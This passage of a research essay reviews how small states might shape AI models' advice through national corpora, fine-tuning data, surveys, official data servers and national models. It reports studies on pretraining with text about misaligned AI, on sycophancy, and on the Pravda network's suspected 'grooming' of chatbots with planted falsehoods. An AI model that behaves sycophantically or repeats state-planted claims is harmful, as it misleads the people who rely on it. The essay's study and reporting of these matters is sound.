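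One simple explanation is that newspapers in a free press compete for readers and print a good deal of criticism of the government, which a model learns when it trains on them. The media supply about 60 per cent of the Estonian National Corpus, so publishing more of the corpus would hardly teach a model to praise the Estonian government.

The mother has no reason to see this as a failure, because the study measures how favourably a model describes a state, not whether its advice suits the people who live there. A model could be scathing about Estonian ministers and still assume, correctly, that a parent may stay at home until a child is three. Estonia's position on the scale therefore shows only that the clearest known sign of influence is absent, not whether Estonian text has influenced this kind of advice.

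The result is also a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from Denmark in many other ways, including how much people write online and how well models handle their languages. Waight and colleagues rule out some other explanations. The pattern largely disappears when the questions concern the United States or China, so the models aren't simply more polite in Turkmen than in Danish. It persists with other measures of media freedom and, in almost every case, when the comparison language is Spanish or Chinese instead of English. It is weaker for questions about named leaders, especially in the Claude models, which tend to avoid judging politicians.

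All four models were old by the time the paper appeared. *Cross-National Audit*, another page on the project's website, repeats the study with nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A panel of six AI judges assessed most of them. The relationship between press freedom and favourable answers held. The new version leaves out questions that a model refused to answer. This removed 33.6 per cent of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2.5 per cent for GPT-5.5, so the DeepSeek results rest on a more selective set.

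Good Authority reports no evidence that governments have influenced models on purpose, but the researchers expect them to try. Planting pages for chatbots to find in a web search would be quicker than waiting for the next training run.

### What a small state could copy

Waight and colleagues hypothesise that an institution has most influence when it produces a large amount of one kind of content, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is rare in training data and mostly confined to one country. Their studies test the part about language more directly than the rest.

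Estonia, Iceland and Denmark each have a language that other countries write little in. Malta does too, but English is also an official language there, and text in Maltese doesn't influence the answers Maltese users get when they ask in English. Text from Colombia, Jamaica and New Zealand would have to compete with everything that other countries write in Spanish or English.

A democracy finds it harder to produce a large volume of consistent text. Its newspapers, parties and churches disagree about how long a mother should stay at home, and nobody gives them a common text. A national corpus preserves that disagreement. Linguists also want the corpus to be as varied as possible, which helps teach a model the language but makes it harder to teach the model one opinion.

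Consistency is more compatible than it might seem with the finding that models learn facts better from varied wording. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, every version of a biography gave the same facts in different words. Chinese state phrases likewise appear in many different pages. In both cases, the message stays the same while the text around it varies. A small state could arrange this only for messages on which its institutions already agree.

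Official rules are a natural place to look for influence that doesn't involve propaganda. For example, a health ministry alone decides when children should be vaccinated, and clinics, schools and newspapers all repeat its schedule. In a supplement to their paper, Waight and colleagues tested this kind of influence using 1,128 recommended ages for vaccine doses from 59 countries. They asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, in each country's main language, how many months old a child should be for each dose, without naming the country.

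Every model gave the American answer most often. Even where a country's schedule differed from the American one, the models gave the American age between 50.8 per cent (Claude 3 Opus) and 68.8 per cent (GPT-4) of the time. If a country gives a dose at three months and the United States gives it at two, a parent who asked in the national language would be told two months more often than not.

Having a larger share of its language's speakers did help a country. For doses that differed from the American schedule, the researchers estimate that GPT-4o gave the country's own age 8 per cent of the time when the country was home to 60 per cent of its language's speakers, and 16.8 per cent of the time when it was home to 98 per cent. Some answers named the national health ministry as their source, although nobody had asked for a source.

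This is probably the closest existing test of what a small state hopes to achieve. The state controlled the content, others repeated it, and the language pointed to a single country, yet the models were still wrong about five times out of six. The test was strict, because an answer had to match the official month exactly. It also didn't separate models that didn't know the national schedule from models that knew it but assumed the child was American. Newer models may well do better. But if text as plain and as often repeated as a vaccination schedule had so little effect on the default, a corpus of mixed prose is unlikely to change the default on parental leave.

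### Writing about how an AI behaves

These studies used text that describes a country, while other research has used text that describes AI systems. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on a lot of text about AI behaving badly makes it more likely to behave badly. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of writing about aligned AI, which acts as its developers and users intend, and misaligned AI, which doesn't.

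Giving more weight to synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave noticeably worse, while giving more weight to documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Tice and colleagues take this as evidence that predictions about AI, good or bad, can be self-fulfilling, and recommend that developers consider alignment during pretraining as well as afterwards.

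One doubt about the Llama study was that the influential text was added to an existing model. In this experiment, the text was part of pretraining and still affected behaviour. The models are larger than many in academic research but small by commercial standards. The researchers also set the documents' weight, which an outside government can't do.

For the mother's question, this suggests using documents in which an AI adviser asks where a parent lives, looks up that country's rules and takes local habits into account. National corpora probably contain no such documents. Their novels and newspapers show how Estonian parents behave, but not how an assistant should. If the result carries over from safety to national customs, documents about an AI adviser would address the default stance more directly than any number of novels.

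Whether or not a government should write such documents, nobody has tested whether they would work. They would have to compete with a large amount of existing writing about AI, most of it in English. A developer might also filter them out as synthetic text, or keep them and later train the model to behave in the opposite way. In Tice and colleagues' models, post-training weakened the effect of the documents but did not remove it.

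## Does the developer's later training undo the effect?

Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 has a main pretraining collection of 4.05 terabytes and a fine-tuning set of 3 gigabytes, about 1,350 times smaller.

The small fine-tuning set may still matter more for a model's default stance. A fine-tuning example, unlike a novel, shows how an assistant answers a parent's question. Post-training also comes last, and developers choose or write the examples to fit their own rules. If every example of career advice assumes an American employer, those examples directly train the model to make that assumption.

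Post-training doesn't erase everything a model learned earlier. For example, the slant that Llama picked up from Chinese state news remained after fine-tuning in English. But in Mor-Lan and colleagues' comparison, instruction tuning increased the American surplus.

### When stances form

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked models' stances through post-training. They fine-tuned pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each on one of two public datasets, the WildChat conversations or Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers. At intervals during training, they collected each model's free-form answers to 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral, and its labels matched the researchers' on 92 per cent of a sample.

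Fine-tuning changed the models' stances substantially and early. In the smallest Llama, fine-tuning on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Alpaca hardly changed neutrality but raised support for immigration by 15 points. The models picked up each dataset's leaning, since 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 per cent of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Nobody compiled either dataset to teach opinions about immigration, and a developer could just as easily change a model's stance on parental leave without thinking about the subject.

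Preference training on two popular public datasets had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, but that seems to understate them, since one training method raised support on climate change by 27 points. They suggest the effect is usually small because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ in style but hardly at all in stance.

To test this, they generated pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. They trained on these pairs with DPO, a common method that makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. When the preferred answers supported immigration, the small Llama's support rose by 53 points, but when they opposed it, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition. PPO, an older method that penalises a model for straying from its fine-tuned version, barely changed its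 stance in either direction. The same national preference data could have a large effect or almost none, depending on which training method the developer chooses.

Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning is just as important in frontier models. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), an informal research update, a Google DeepMind team fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash but skipped the later training stages. On tests such as refusing harmful requests, these models behaved much like the released ones. The tests didn't cover culture, and the comparison can't separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of pretraining, because all the models had been through both.

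*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) examines sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user's opinion, in 29 model lineages. The pattern of which questions a released model gives way on was almost absent before post-training. In some lineages this pattern formed only in the final stages, so fine-tuning isn't always the decisive step.

The evidence for pretraining's influence comes from OLMo 3. Ceron and colleagues asked the model about 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites and grouped its answers into eight issues, such as migration and welfare. Before fine-tuning, the model's positions correlated with those in its pretraining text at about 0.91. After fine-tuning, they correlated with those in the fine-tuning text at 0.96. Ceron and colleagues take this to mean that pretraining had already established most of the match between the model's positions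 and its training text.

The numbers are less decisive than they look, because they cover only eight issues and all the datasets lean the same way on them. A model that took its positions entirely from the fine-tuning text would also match the pretraining text. The fine-tuning set has a smaller share of political documents than the pretraining data but a stronger slant, with about six left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, compared with roughly two in the pretraining data. For Estonia, the question is what happens when national text and the developer's examples disagree, which this correlation doesn't test.

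### How much culture reaches post-training

If fine-tuning shapes a model's stances, a small country needs to know how often it appears in fine-tuning data. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) at Cohere Labs, the research arm of the Canadian developer Cohere, used a language model to label 5.6 million samples from ten datasets. They counted a sample as cultural if it concerned local facts, customs, preferences or prejudices, or simply mentioned things like food and holidays.

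| | Web text (CulturaX) | Fine-tuning (Dolci) | Preferences (UltraFeedback) | Reasoning (OpenThoughts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural share of all samples | 65.0% | 12.1% | 17.9% | 0.8% |
| Number of legal samples | 70,449 | 11,169 | 830 | 15 |
| Cultural share of legal samples | 58.4% | 20.9% | 14.6% | 0% |

The labelled part of Dolci, the OLMo 3 fine-tuning set, contains about 2,300 legal prompts with any cultural content, and UltraFeedback contains about 120. Those totals are for all countries combined, so a model trained on these sets gets almost no practice answering questions about Estonian family law.

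The figures probably exaggerate the fall from web text to post-training data. The researchers took 100,000 English documents from CulturaX and up to 10,000 in each other language, which gives small languages far more weight than a normal training run would. They also labelled whole web pages but only the prompts in the post-training sets, and a long page is more likely than a prompt to mention a place or a festival.

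People also disagree about what counts as cultural. Agreement among three human annotators ranged from 0.24 to 0.57, depending on the language. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The model's agreement with the human majority ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi. This disagreement probably doesn't explain a fall from 65 per cent to 12 per cent, but it makes the gap between 12 and 18 per cent much less certain.

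The paper is also inconsistent about that smaller gap. In its text, the preference data (UltraFeedback) has a smaller cultural share than the fine-tuning data (Dolci), but its overall figures show the reverse. Dolci has the higher cultural share in seven of eleven subjects, including law, but its overall share is lower because 42 per cent of its labelled samples are mathematics. With UltraFeedback's mix of subjects, Dolci's cultural share would be about 20 per cent, slightly above UltraFeedback's.

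Sahu and colleagues then fine-tuned a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters on 3.1 million examples, which they made by translating English prompts from Dolci into 66 other languages. In one run they added the labels, which give details such as subject, place and type of cultural content, to the prompts and in front of the answers. They left out many labels at random so the model would also learn to work without them.

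Accuracy on NormAd, a test of what people in different countries find socially acceptable, was 73.4 per cent with labels and 65.4 per cent after the same training without them. The labels raised accuracy by 6 points on a test of social bias, but lowered it by 1 point on BLEnD, which tests knowledge of everyday life. The researchers also tried a simpler approach, further training a finished version of the model on only the 475,000 examples labelled as cultural. This added just 0.2 points on NormAd and lowered the mathematics score by 5 points.

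### Training on surveys and local norms

Most governments already have surveys of what their citizens think, which look like ideal material for post-training. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tried a simple version of this with the Polish model Bielik-11B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. They asked each model to answer as a person of a given country, sex, age and education, and to rate the importance of God in that person's life from 1 to 10. They compared the answers with the World Values Survey and picked the five groups each model imitated worst.

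They then fine-tuned each model on the most common answers its five groups gave to other survey questions, none about religion. Training used 1,180 question-and-answer pairs for Bielik and 1,003 for Qwen, and took less than 15 minutes per model on one chip. The error fell by 16.8 per cent for Bielik, whose five groups were all American, and rose by 13.9 per cent for Qwen, whose five groups were all Chinese.

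Training on answers about politics and work improved Bielik's predictions about Americans' religion, so it seems to have learned something general about Americans. But its error also fell for Slovaks, who are about as religious as Americans, and rose by 50 per cent for the mostly secular Chinese. Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that the training had pushed the model's answers upwards for everyone. A company with users in both America and China would be unlikely to accept that result. The study also covers only one question, and the models answered it with a single number.

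*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) used much more data and a larger model. Ziaei took Tülu 3, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with openly documented post-training by the Allen Institute, and trained it further on 100,000 answers to 15 World Values Survey questions from people in 12 countries. On six other questions from the survey, the share of individual answers the model predicted correctly rose from 49.7 to 57.9 per cent. Always guessing the most common answer to each question would have scored 52.6 per cent.

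The model became more accurate partly by treating people in the same country as more alike. Ziaei found that after the survey training, the spread of the predicted answers was on average 50 per cent of the spread among real respondents, and only 11 per cent for Nigeria. On whether a man is justified in beating his wife, the model predicted "never" for all 1,544 respondents, although Kenyans averaged 3.4 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) also found that survey training brought models closer to a culture's average answers but made their answers less diverse.

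General post-training had already removed much of the spread in Llama's predictions. Before it, they varied about 20 per cent more than real people's answers, for both Western and non-Western countries. After the first stage of Tülu 3, the spread was 81 per cent of the human level for the five Western countries and 43 per cent for the other seven, while accuracy rose by less than a point. Some of the original spread was presumably noise, but that wouldn't explain why the non-Western countries lost so much more of it. Qwen 3.5 9B, however, showed only a small gap between the two groups.

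These tests all stay within the survey format. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, tested whether survey training also helps models recognise offensive language. They trained separate versions of several models for ten cultures and tested them on 68,607 texts. With survey training alone, the average score of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B chat model fell from 30.0 to 28.0 out of 100. The culture-specific versions also weren't clearly distinct, and the one trained for a given culture was often not the best at judging that culture's texts.

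Adding scenarios about local etiquette from NormAd raised the Llama score to 40.9 and made the versions more distinct. Google's Gemma 2 gained less than one point, and Qwen 2.5 got slightly worse. Llama had done poorly partly because it often gave unusable answers, so some of these changes may come from following instructions better rather than understanding culture better. Classifying a text as offensive is also a very different task from advising a mother.

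A government can't easily tell in advance which material will work. In *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness*, Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on public Arabic, Chinese and Japanese datasets, with 9 to 13 datasets per language. They measured properties such as variety of wording and similarity of meaning, then tested whether choosing examples by these properties worked better than choosing them at random. Most of the Arabic and Japanese selections contained about 2,000 examples.

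In Japanese, the best rule beat random choice in 8 of 15 comparisons and lost in one. In Arabic, a different rule won nine and lost two, but it gave the Mistral model its largest gain with one Arabic dataset and its largest loss with another. The Chinese results were weaker. The comparisons were with models fine-tuned on randomly chosen examples, so these counts don't show how much the fine-tuning itself helped. The counts also combine multiple-choice questions with some open-ended questions about values.

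Nobody has therefore shown that training on a country's survey answers changes the advice a model gives. Bhatia and colleagues' results are more encouraging, since their models did change in free conversation, but they trained the models on written answers rather than numbers on a scale. If Estonia wants models to give different advice on parental leave, it should probably supply written advice.

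### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

Many researchers assume that models already know enough about most cultures and only need the right prompt to use that knowledge. Arif and colleagues' models gave better local advice when the question named the country, which fits this view. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that changing the language of a prompt can move a model's answers considerably towards a country's opinions. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to shift a model's position on a map of world cultures without retraining, by adjusting its internal activity while it answers. If models rarely lack the knowledge, a sentence in a system prompt could do more for Estonia than publishing another billion words of text.

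Sahu and colleagues disagree in a paper subtitled "You Can't Align What isn't in the Data". No prompt can bring out a rule that the model never learned, and web text covers countries unevenly even within one language. Among the Spanish cultural samples in CulturaX that mention a place, 31.5 per cent concern Spain and 4.5 per cent Colombia. This imbalance would help explain why models invent Colombian legal provisions.

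Their own experiment supports the opposing view more than the subtitle suggests. The labels added no new text about any country, yet the score on social norms rose by eight points. A likely explanation is that the model learned to identify the relevant place and culture before answering, which helped it use information it already had. Knowledge of everyday life, which labels can't supply, didn't improve.

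The two sides may be right about different things. The model often lacks details of national law, but it has often learned broad social norms and needs a cue to apply them. If it doesn't apply local standards by default, the reason may be that the developer's data contains too few examples of an assistant doing so unprompted. A larger national corpus wouldn't supply those examples.

Before publishing anything, an Estonian ministry could test whether a model lacks the relevant facts or just fails to use them. It would ask the model a few hundred ordinary questions twice, once as citizens ask them and once with the country named. If naming Estonia corrects an answer, the model already has the facts and needs training in using them. Otherwise, the published data needs to supply the facts.

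### What a government could publish for this stage

Questions with sample answers are the most direct material. One could be the Estonian mother's question, written in Estonian without naming the country, followed by an answer that applies the 475 days and doesn't treat an early return to work as the obvious choice. Bielik's results suggest that the set should also include the same question from parents in Finland or the United States, with answers that suit those countries, so that the model learns to adapt its advice instead of recommending long leave to everybody. Nobody seems to have tested this.

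A national set could make up a much larger share of the fine-tuning data than of the pretraining data. A set the size of the Estonian Llama project's 46,000 language questions would be about 2 per cent of the fine-tuning set Dolci, while one pass over the whole national corpus would be under 0.06 per cent of a pretraining run like Llama 3's. Frontier developers may use much larger fine-tuning sets, and giving 2 per cent of one to a country as small as Estonia would be hard to justify to everyone else.

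Preference judgements should compare answers that differ in stance, because training on pairs that differ only in style barely changes a model's stance. For parental leave, both answers could be fluent and state the law correctly, but one would assume that the mother wants to return to work quickly and the other would ask about her plans. Estonian parents would then choose between them, whereas UltraFeedback's ratings come from an AI model.

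Developers of open models use public material of this kind. Aya, a dataset that Cohere's research arm built with volunteers around the world, contains about 204,000 questions and answers. Sahu and colleagues' labels mark 68 per cent of the labelled ones as cultural. Tülu 3's fine-tuning mixture includes about 100,000 examples from Aya. These examples evidently didn't prevent the loss of variety that Ziaei measured in non-Western countries, so inclusion in the mixture doesn't guarantee influence.

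There is much less evidence for frontier models, because their developers don't list their fine-tuning examples. OpenAI used feedback from Icelandic volunteers for GPT-4, but got it through a partnership rather than a public download.

Developers may accept a test more readily than a dataset, because a test takes no space in the training data and leaves them free to choose how to improve the score. They already use tests that outsiders built. Cohere's team judged its labels with NormAd and BLEnD, and Alibaba's researchers used regional school examinations to measure the results of their cultural training.

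A test of default stance would need open questions that don't name the country, and Estonian readers would have to grade at least a sample of the answers. The state could publish some questions to show developers what it wants and keep the rest offline, as Devine and colleagues do with their Gaelic test. It would also have to rerun the test on each new model and publish the scores, as Ireland does with its leaderboard. Nobody has yet shown that a developer changed its training because of Ireland's ranking.

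## What changes when the model can look the text up?

Text that a government publishes for training takes months to reach users, if it ever does, but an assistant with web search can use a government page as soon as a search engine has indexed it.

Suppose the Estonian mother asks how much benefit she will receive in 2026. The model either answers from memory or searches. To search, it writes a query, perhaps "Estonia parental benefit ceiling 2026", and a search engine returns a ranked list of pages or passages. The assistant's software adds these to the model's input. The model then answers from them or searches again.

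The ranking can fail in small languages. Keyword search looks for passages that share words with the query. Embedding search turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar. It can match "time off with a baby" to "parental leave", but only if the embedding model has learned the language well. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Framework for the Nepali Legal Domain Question Answering* (2026) tested both methods on Nepali court decisions. The best keyword method put a correct passage first 91 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the best multilingual embedding model.

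### Legal answers with and without retrieval

Since January 2025, German tenants have been able to object to an eviction notice by email. Before then, the law required a signed letter. A model trained before the change will tell a tenant that the email is invalid. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested models on 115 questions about German rules that changed after the models' training data ended.

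From memory, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached the right outcome in 24 per cent of cases. Web search raised this to 63 per cent, and a collection of statutes showing when each version applied raised it to between 83 and 87 per cent. GPT-5.1 scored 40 per cent from memory, 47 per cent with web search and 83 per cent with the dated statutes. Many of the questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would do fairly well. Neither model gave fully correct reasoning for any question from memory, but with the dated statutes they did so about half the time. The questions came from six statutes whose text was presumably in the collection, so a real service would probably do worse.

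Web search was especially unreliable for past events because it tended to return the current law. This matters more to a court deciding an old dispute than to a parent planning her leave. Prior and colleagues took their dated statutes from a private website because Germany has no official, public, machine-readable database of past consolidated laws. A smaller state could provide one by giving every version of every section a permanent address and stating when it was in force.

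*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) is a much newer test of models on Thai law. Thailand is not small, but it hosts no frontier developer. The test gave 33 models 500 questions drawn from Thai court decisions, and AI judges marked the answers out of 10 using the Thai Bar Council's criteria. Each model answered first from memory, then with a tool that searched the law in force at the time of the case, and finally with the sections the court had relied on.

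| | From memory | With search | Given the court's sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 7.78 | 8.04 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 6.17 | 7.54 | 7.63 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | 3.79 | 6.39 | 6.38 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.49 | 4.62 | 5.36 |
| OpenThai 2.0 Legal (open-weight) | 1.18 | 0.87 | 1.92 |

Search helped 27 of the 33 models, and generally helped most when a model knew little Thai law but searched often. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 2.6 points and cost about two cents a question. The best models gained less because they already knew a lot. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections of Thai law from memory, and all of them existed. This is a large improvement over the Colombian results, although an existing section can still be the wrong one for the case.

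Six models did worse with the search tool, mostly because they rarely or never used it. One was OpenThai 2.0 Legal, a model trained further on Thai legal text. Its base model searched about three times per question, but the legal version never searched, and with the tool available it scored lower than the base model.

*GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) is less encouraging. It asked seven open-weight models for complete legal opinions on 81 German public-law cases and scored the opinions out of 100. Supplying statutes found by any of eight search methods raised scores by at most 4.1 points. Even the best method found less than a quarter of the relevant provisions, but better search would not have helped much, since supplying the statutes cited in the reference solution added only 2 to 6 points.

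Much of the difference between the two German studies comes from the tasks they used. A question about an eviction notice may depend on one changed sentence, which a search can supply. A legal opinion also requires the writer to spot the issues and argue them. The mother's question about the benefit ceiling is like the eviction question, while her question about when to return to work needs more judgement.

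In the German cases, state law made up 39 per cent of the provisions cited in the reference solutions, but the federal database contained none of it. Even a perfect search of that database would not find a Bavarian statute. Any self-governing territory whose laws are missing from the national collection has the same problem.

Training still matters when a model can search, because a model that has learned a country's law is better at looking it up. In one method, a model listed provisions likely to be relevant, and the software fetched them by number. This found 9.0 per cent of the relevant provisions, compared with 3.5 per cent for an ordinary text search. For state law, however, it did slightly worse than the search, perhaps because the model had learned fewer of those provisions by name.

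### Opening official data to AI assistants

Putting documents online isn't always enough to make them usable by software. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026), a test built from court registries, left out Latvia because its records lacked fields for the outcome and subject of a case, and Germany because its subject field was empty. Lithuania was the only Baltic country whose registry had the necessary fields. Judgments in legal databases that block crawlers are also largely missing from web search.

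Some governments now let assistants query their databases directly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. The World Bank's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) for AI-centric Data Dissemination* gives the example of a question about Nigeria's economic growth in 2020. The assistant sends the database a code for the indicator, the country and the year, receives the official figure and includes it in the answer with its source. Because the assistant queries the official database directly, the agency's page doesn't have to rank high in search results.

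Latvia is the clearest example from a small state. The servers described in the Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia's *MCP Servers* give free access to more than 1,000 statistical tables, some with data going back to 1920, and to foreign trade figures and over 107,000 job vacancies. India's statistics office launched a trial server in February 2026, according to Myind's *NSO launches Beta MCP server to make government data AI-ready* (2026). Construction World's *Government Launches Model Context Protocol Server* reports that the office has since expanded it from seven statistical products to 21.

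The US Government Publishing Office announced a similar server for official federal documents in January 2026. It is the only one of these servers to offer legislation, in the form of federal statutes, and FedScoop quotes the office as expecting legal researchers to benefit. The office's announcement, *AI Agents Meet Federal Data*, points out that looking documents up avoids the time and cost of training a model on them. Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues (2026) reported in *USDC Fellows publish report on using AI to access federal open data* that MCP servers improved the accuracy of data retrieval by 95 per cent in a separate pilot with federal data. The pilot tested how well models find data, so it provides little evidence about legal advice.

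An official server helps only people whose assistant is connected to it. Latvia publishes instructions for adding its servers. A ministry or a software company might follow them, but a parent asking about leave probably won't. An ordinary web page that ranks well in search results is still more useful to that parent, unless the assistant's developer connects the official server for all users.

Official translations could help people who ask in another language, such as the Finnish employer who asks in English about Estonian leave. They would also give the model official English terms for Estonian legal concepts, so it wouldn't have to choose its own. But if the translation lags behind the original, a search in English may return the old benefit ceiling. Each translated page should therefore show the date of the Estonian version it translates and link to the current one.

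A model can retrieve the right text and still misstate it. *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (2026) notes that several existing legal AI systems retrieve the law but never check whether the final answer is faithful to it. OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) recommends that statistical offices monitor how others reformulate their figures after publication. A benefits office could similarly ask the main chatbots the same hundred questions every month.

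### Searching does not change the default

Retrieval works only if the model searches, and a model that has learned the old ceiling may answer without searching. Without search, the models in Prior and colleagues' study usually applied outdated law confidently instead of expressing uncertainty, although Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined to answer 22 of the 115 questions.

The model's assumptions also influence what it searches for. If the mother asks when she should go back to work and doesn't mention Estonia, the model might search in English for general advice and find mostly American pages. This may be one reason Ceron and colleagues saw more unwarranted American defaults with web search on than off. If the model searches for Estonian rules, it will find the 475 days, but its training still largely determines whether it treats a long leave as normal or as a risk to her career.

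A search can at least supply information about norms. If the statistics office published how long Estonian parents usually stay at home, the model could tell the mother that her colleagues would probably find a long leave ordinary. Nobody seems to have tested whether having that information would also change what the model recommends.

### The Pravda network

Governments can also use retrieval to spread falsehoods. The best-known suspected case is Pravda, a Moscow-based network of 150 web domains that had published about 3.6 million articles by early 2025. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5 per cent of answers, debunked them in 48.2 per cent and gave no clear verdict in the rest.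 NewsGuard concluded that the network was "grooming" language models by flooding the web with text for them to train on or find in searches.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, disputes this. The researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025, repeating each from Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 5 per cent supported a false claim, and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site. Nearly all of those citations came in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream media hadn't covered. The researchers attribute them to data voids, subjects on which good sources are so scarce that a search returns bad ones. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure ones, and for counting some answers that had flagged the claims as false.

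The choice of questions can't explain the whole gap between 33 and 5 per cent. Ten of the reply's 13 questions were also narrow, and they produced 320 of the answers. Even if all 21 answers that supported a false claim were among those 320, the rate for narrow questions would be under 7 per cent. Differences in scoring and in the chatbots tested probably account for much of the rest.

The two explanations are also compatible, since flooding should work best where there is little else to find. Lawfare argues that both happen, with some falsehoods reaching chatbots because they have spread widely across the web and others coming from deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems.

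Newer tests show that data voids remain a problem. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested models on subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated a contested or false claim in about 70 per cent of 128 answers. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60 per cent of the answers that repeated one, compared with 20 per cent for Mistral. The researchers picked questions to expose the weakness, so ordinary users should encounter such claims much less often.

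The researchers then blocked 191 suspect sites from Claude's searches. The sites had appeared in the results for 30 of 34 answers, and the block reduced that to one. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed (10 and 13 of the 34), though the sample is too small to rule out an effect.

A much larger study from Latvia complicates the data-void explanation. For NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants around the 2026 parliamentary election. The share of answers that cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states depended heavily on the language:

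| Language of the answer | Cited a hostile-state source |
|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% |
| English | 9.8% |
| Latvian | 4.0% |

The Pravda network accounted for only 1 per cent of these citations, and most of the others were to openly Russian state media and institutions. The citations were most common on well-documented subjects, so a shortage of sources can't be the cause there. They also didn't increase before the election, which suggests that the assistants' ordinary way of choosing sources matters more than a campaign. The answers were generally factual. This study measures whose pages the assistants cite, whereas the GDI study measures whether they repeat false claims.

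The figure for Latvian is encouraging for a small state. Few foreign governments write much in Latvian, so an assistant that searches in it will probably find mainly Latvian sources. Residents who ask in Russian don't have this protection, and Estonia has many Russian speakers too. If Estonia published its parental leave rules in Russian as well as Estonian, assistants would have a better source to cite.

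### When the state is the only source

GDI's researchers asked chatbots whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Claude found only Russian state media reports quoting the defence ministry, and said so. Mistral's answers varied when it was asked repeatedly, and some presented the capture as fact. One ministry's statement was enough to produce those answers because the search found nothing that contradicted it.

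The same mechanism can spread accurate information. Few sites explain the current ceiling on Estonia's parental benefit, and the Social Insurance Board is the obvious authority. A clear, dated page from the board could therefore determine most answers about the ceiling, even though it would be a negligible part of any training run. Mistakes would spread just as easily, since other sites may not have the right figure. If the board forgot to update the page, chatbots could give thousands of parents the wrong amount and cite the government as the source.

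The board has no such advantage on when to return to work. Employers, doctors, newspapers and parents around the world have written an enormous amount about it, so an official page from Tallinn would be one source among many.

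## What does a jurisdiction gain by training its own model?

When a government publishes text for training or search, foreign companies decide what their models do with it. Training a national model lets the government make those decisions itself. In Switzerland, the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre trained Apertus from scratch and released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Norway's National Library instead adapted Google's open-weight Gemma 3 into Borealis, which it released in May 2026 in five sizes of up to 27 billion parameters.

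### The Swiss AI Charter

The Apertus team pretrained its models on 15 trillion tokens, about 40 per cent of them in languages other than English. It left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even where older copies existed. It also published its data, its code and the Swiss AI Charter, which states the values it wanted the models to follow.

According to *Apertus* (2025), the first technical report, the team based the charter's 11 articles on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building and federalism. Most of the articles would suit an assistant anywhere, since they cover standards such as answering clearly, verifying facts and refusing harmful requests. Under the article most clearly linked to Swiss politics, the AI should support fair and constructive group decisions.

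The team then asked 163 Swiss residents how far a chatbot should follow each article. On average, 97.3 per cent of non-neutral answers were in favour. Even the least popular article, on not giving licensed professional advice, got 92.6 per cent. The team took this as a sign that the charter captures shared Swiss values, but the survey is too limited to show that. The residents judged articles they had no part in writing, and the team surveyed nobody abroad, where people would probably also want accurate answers. The residents ranked verified facts and sound reasoning first in importance, and collective decision-making among the lowest.

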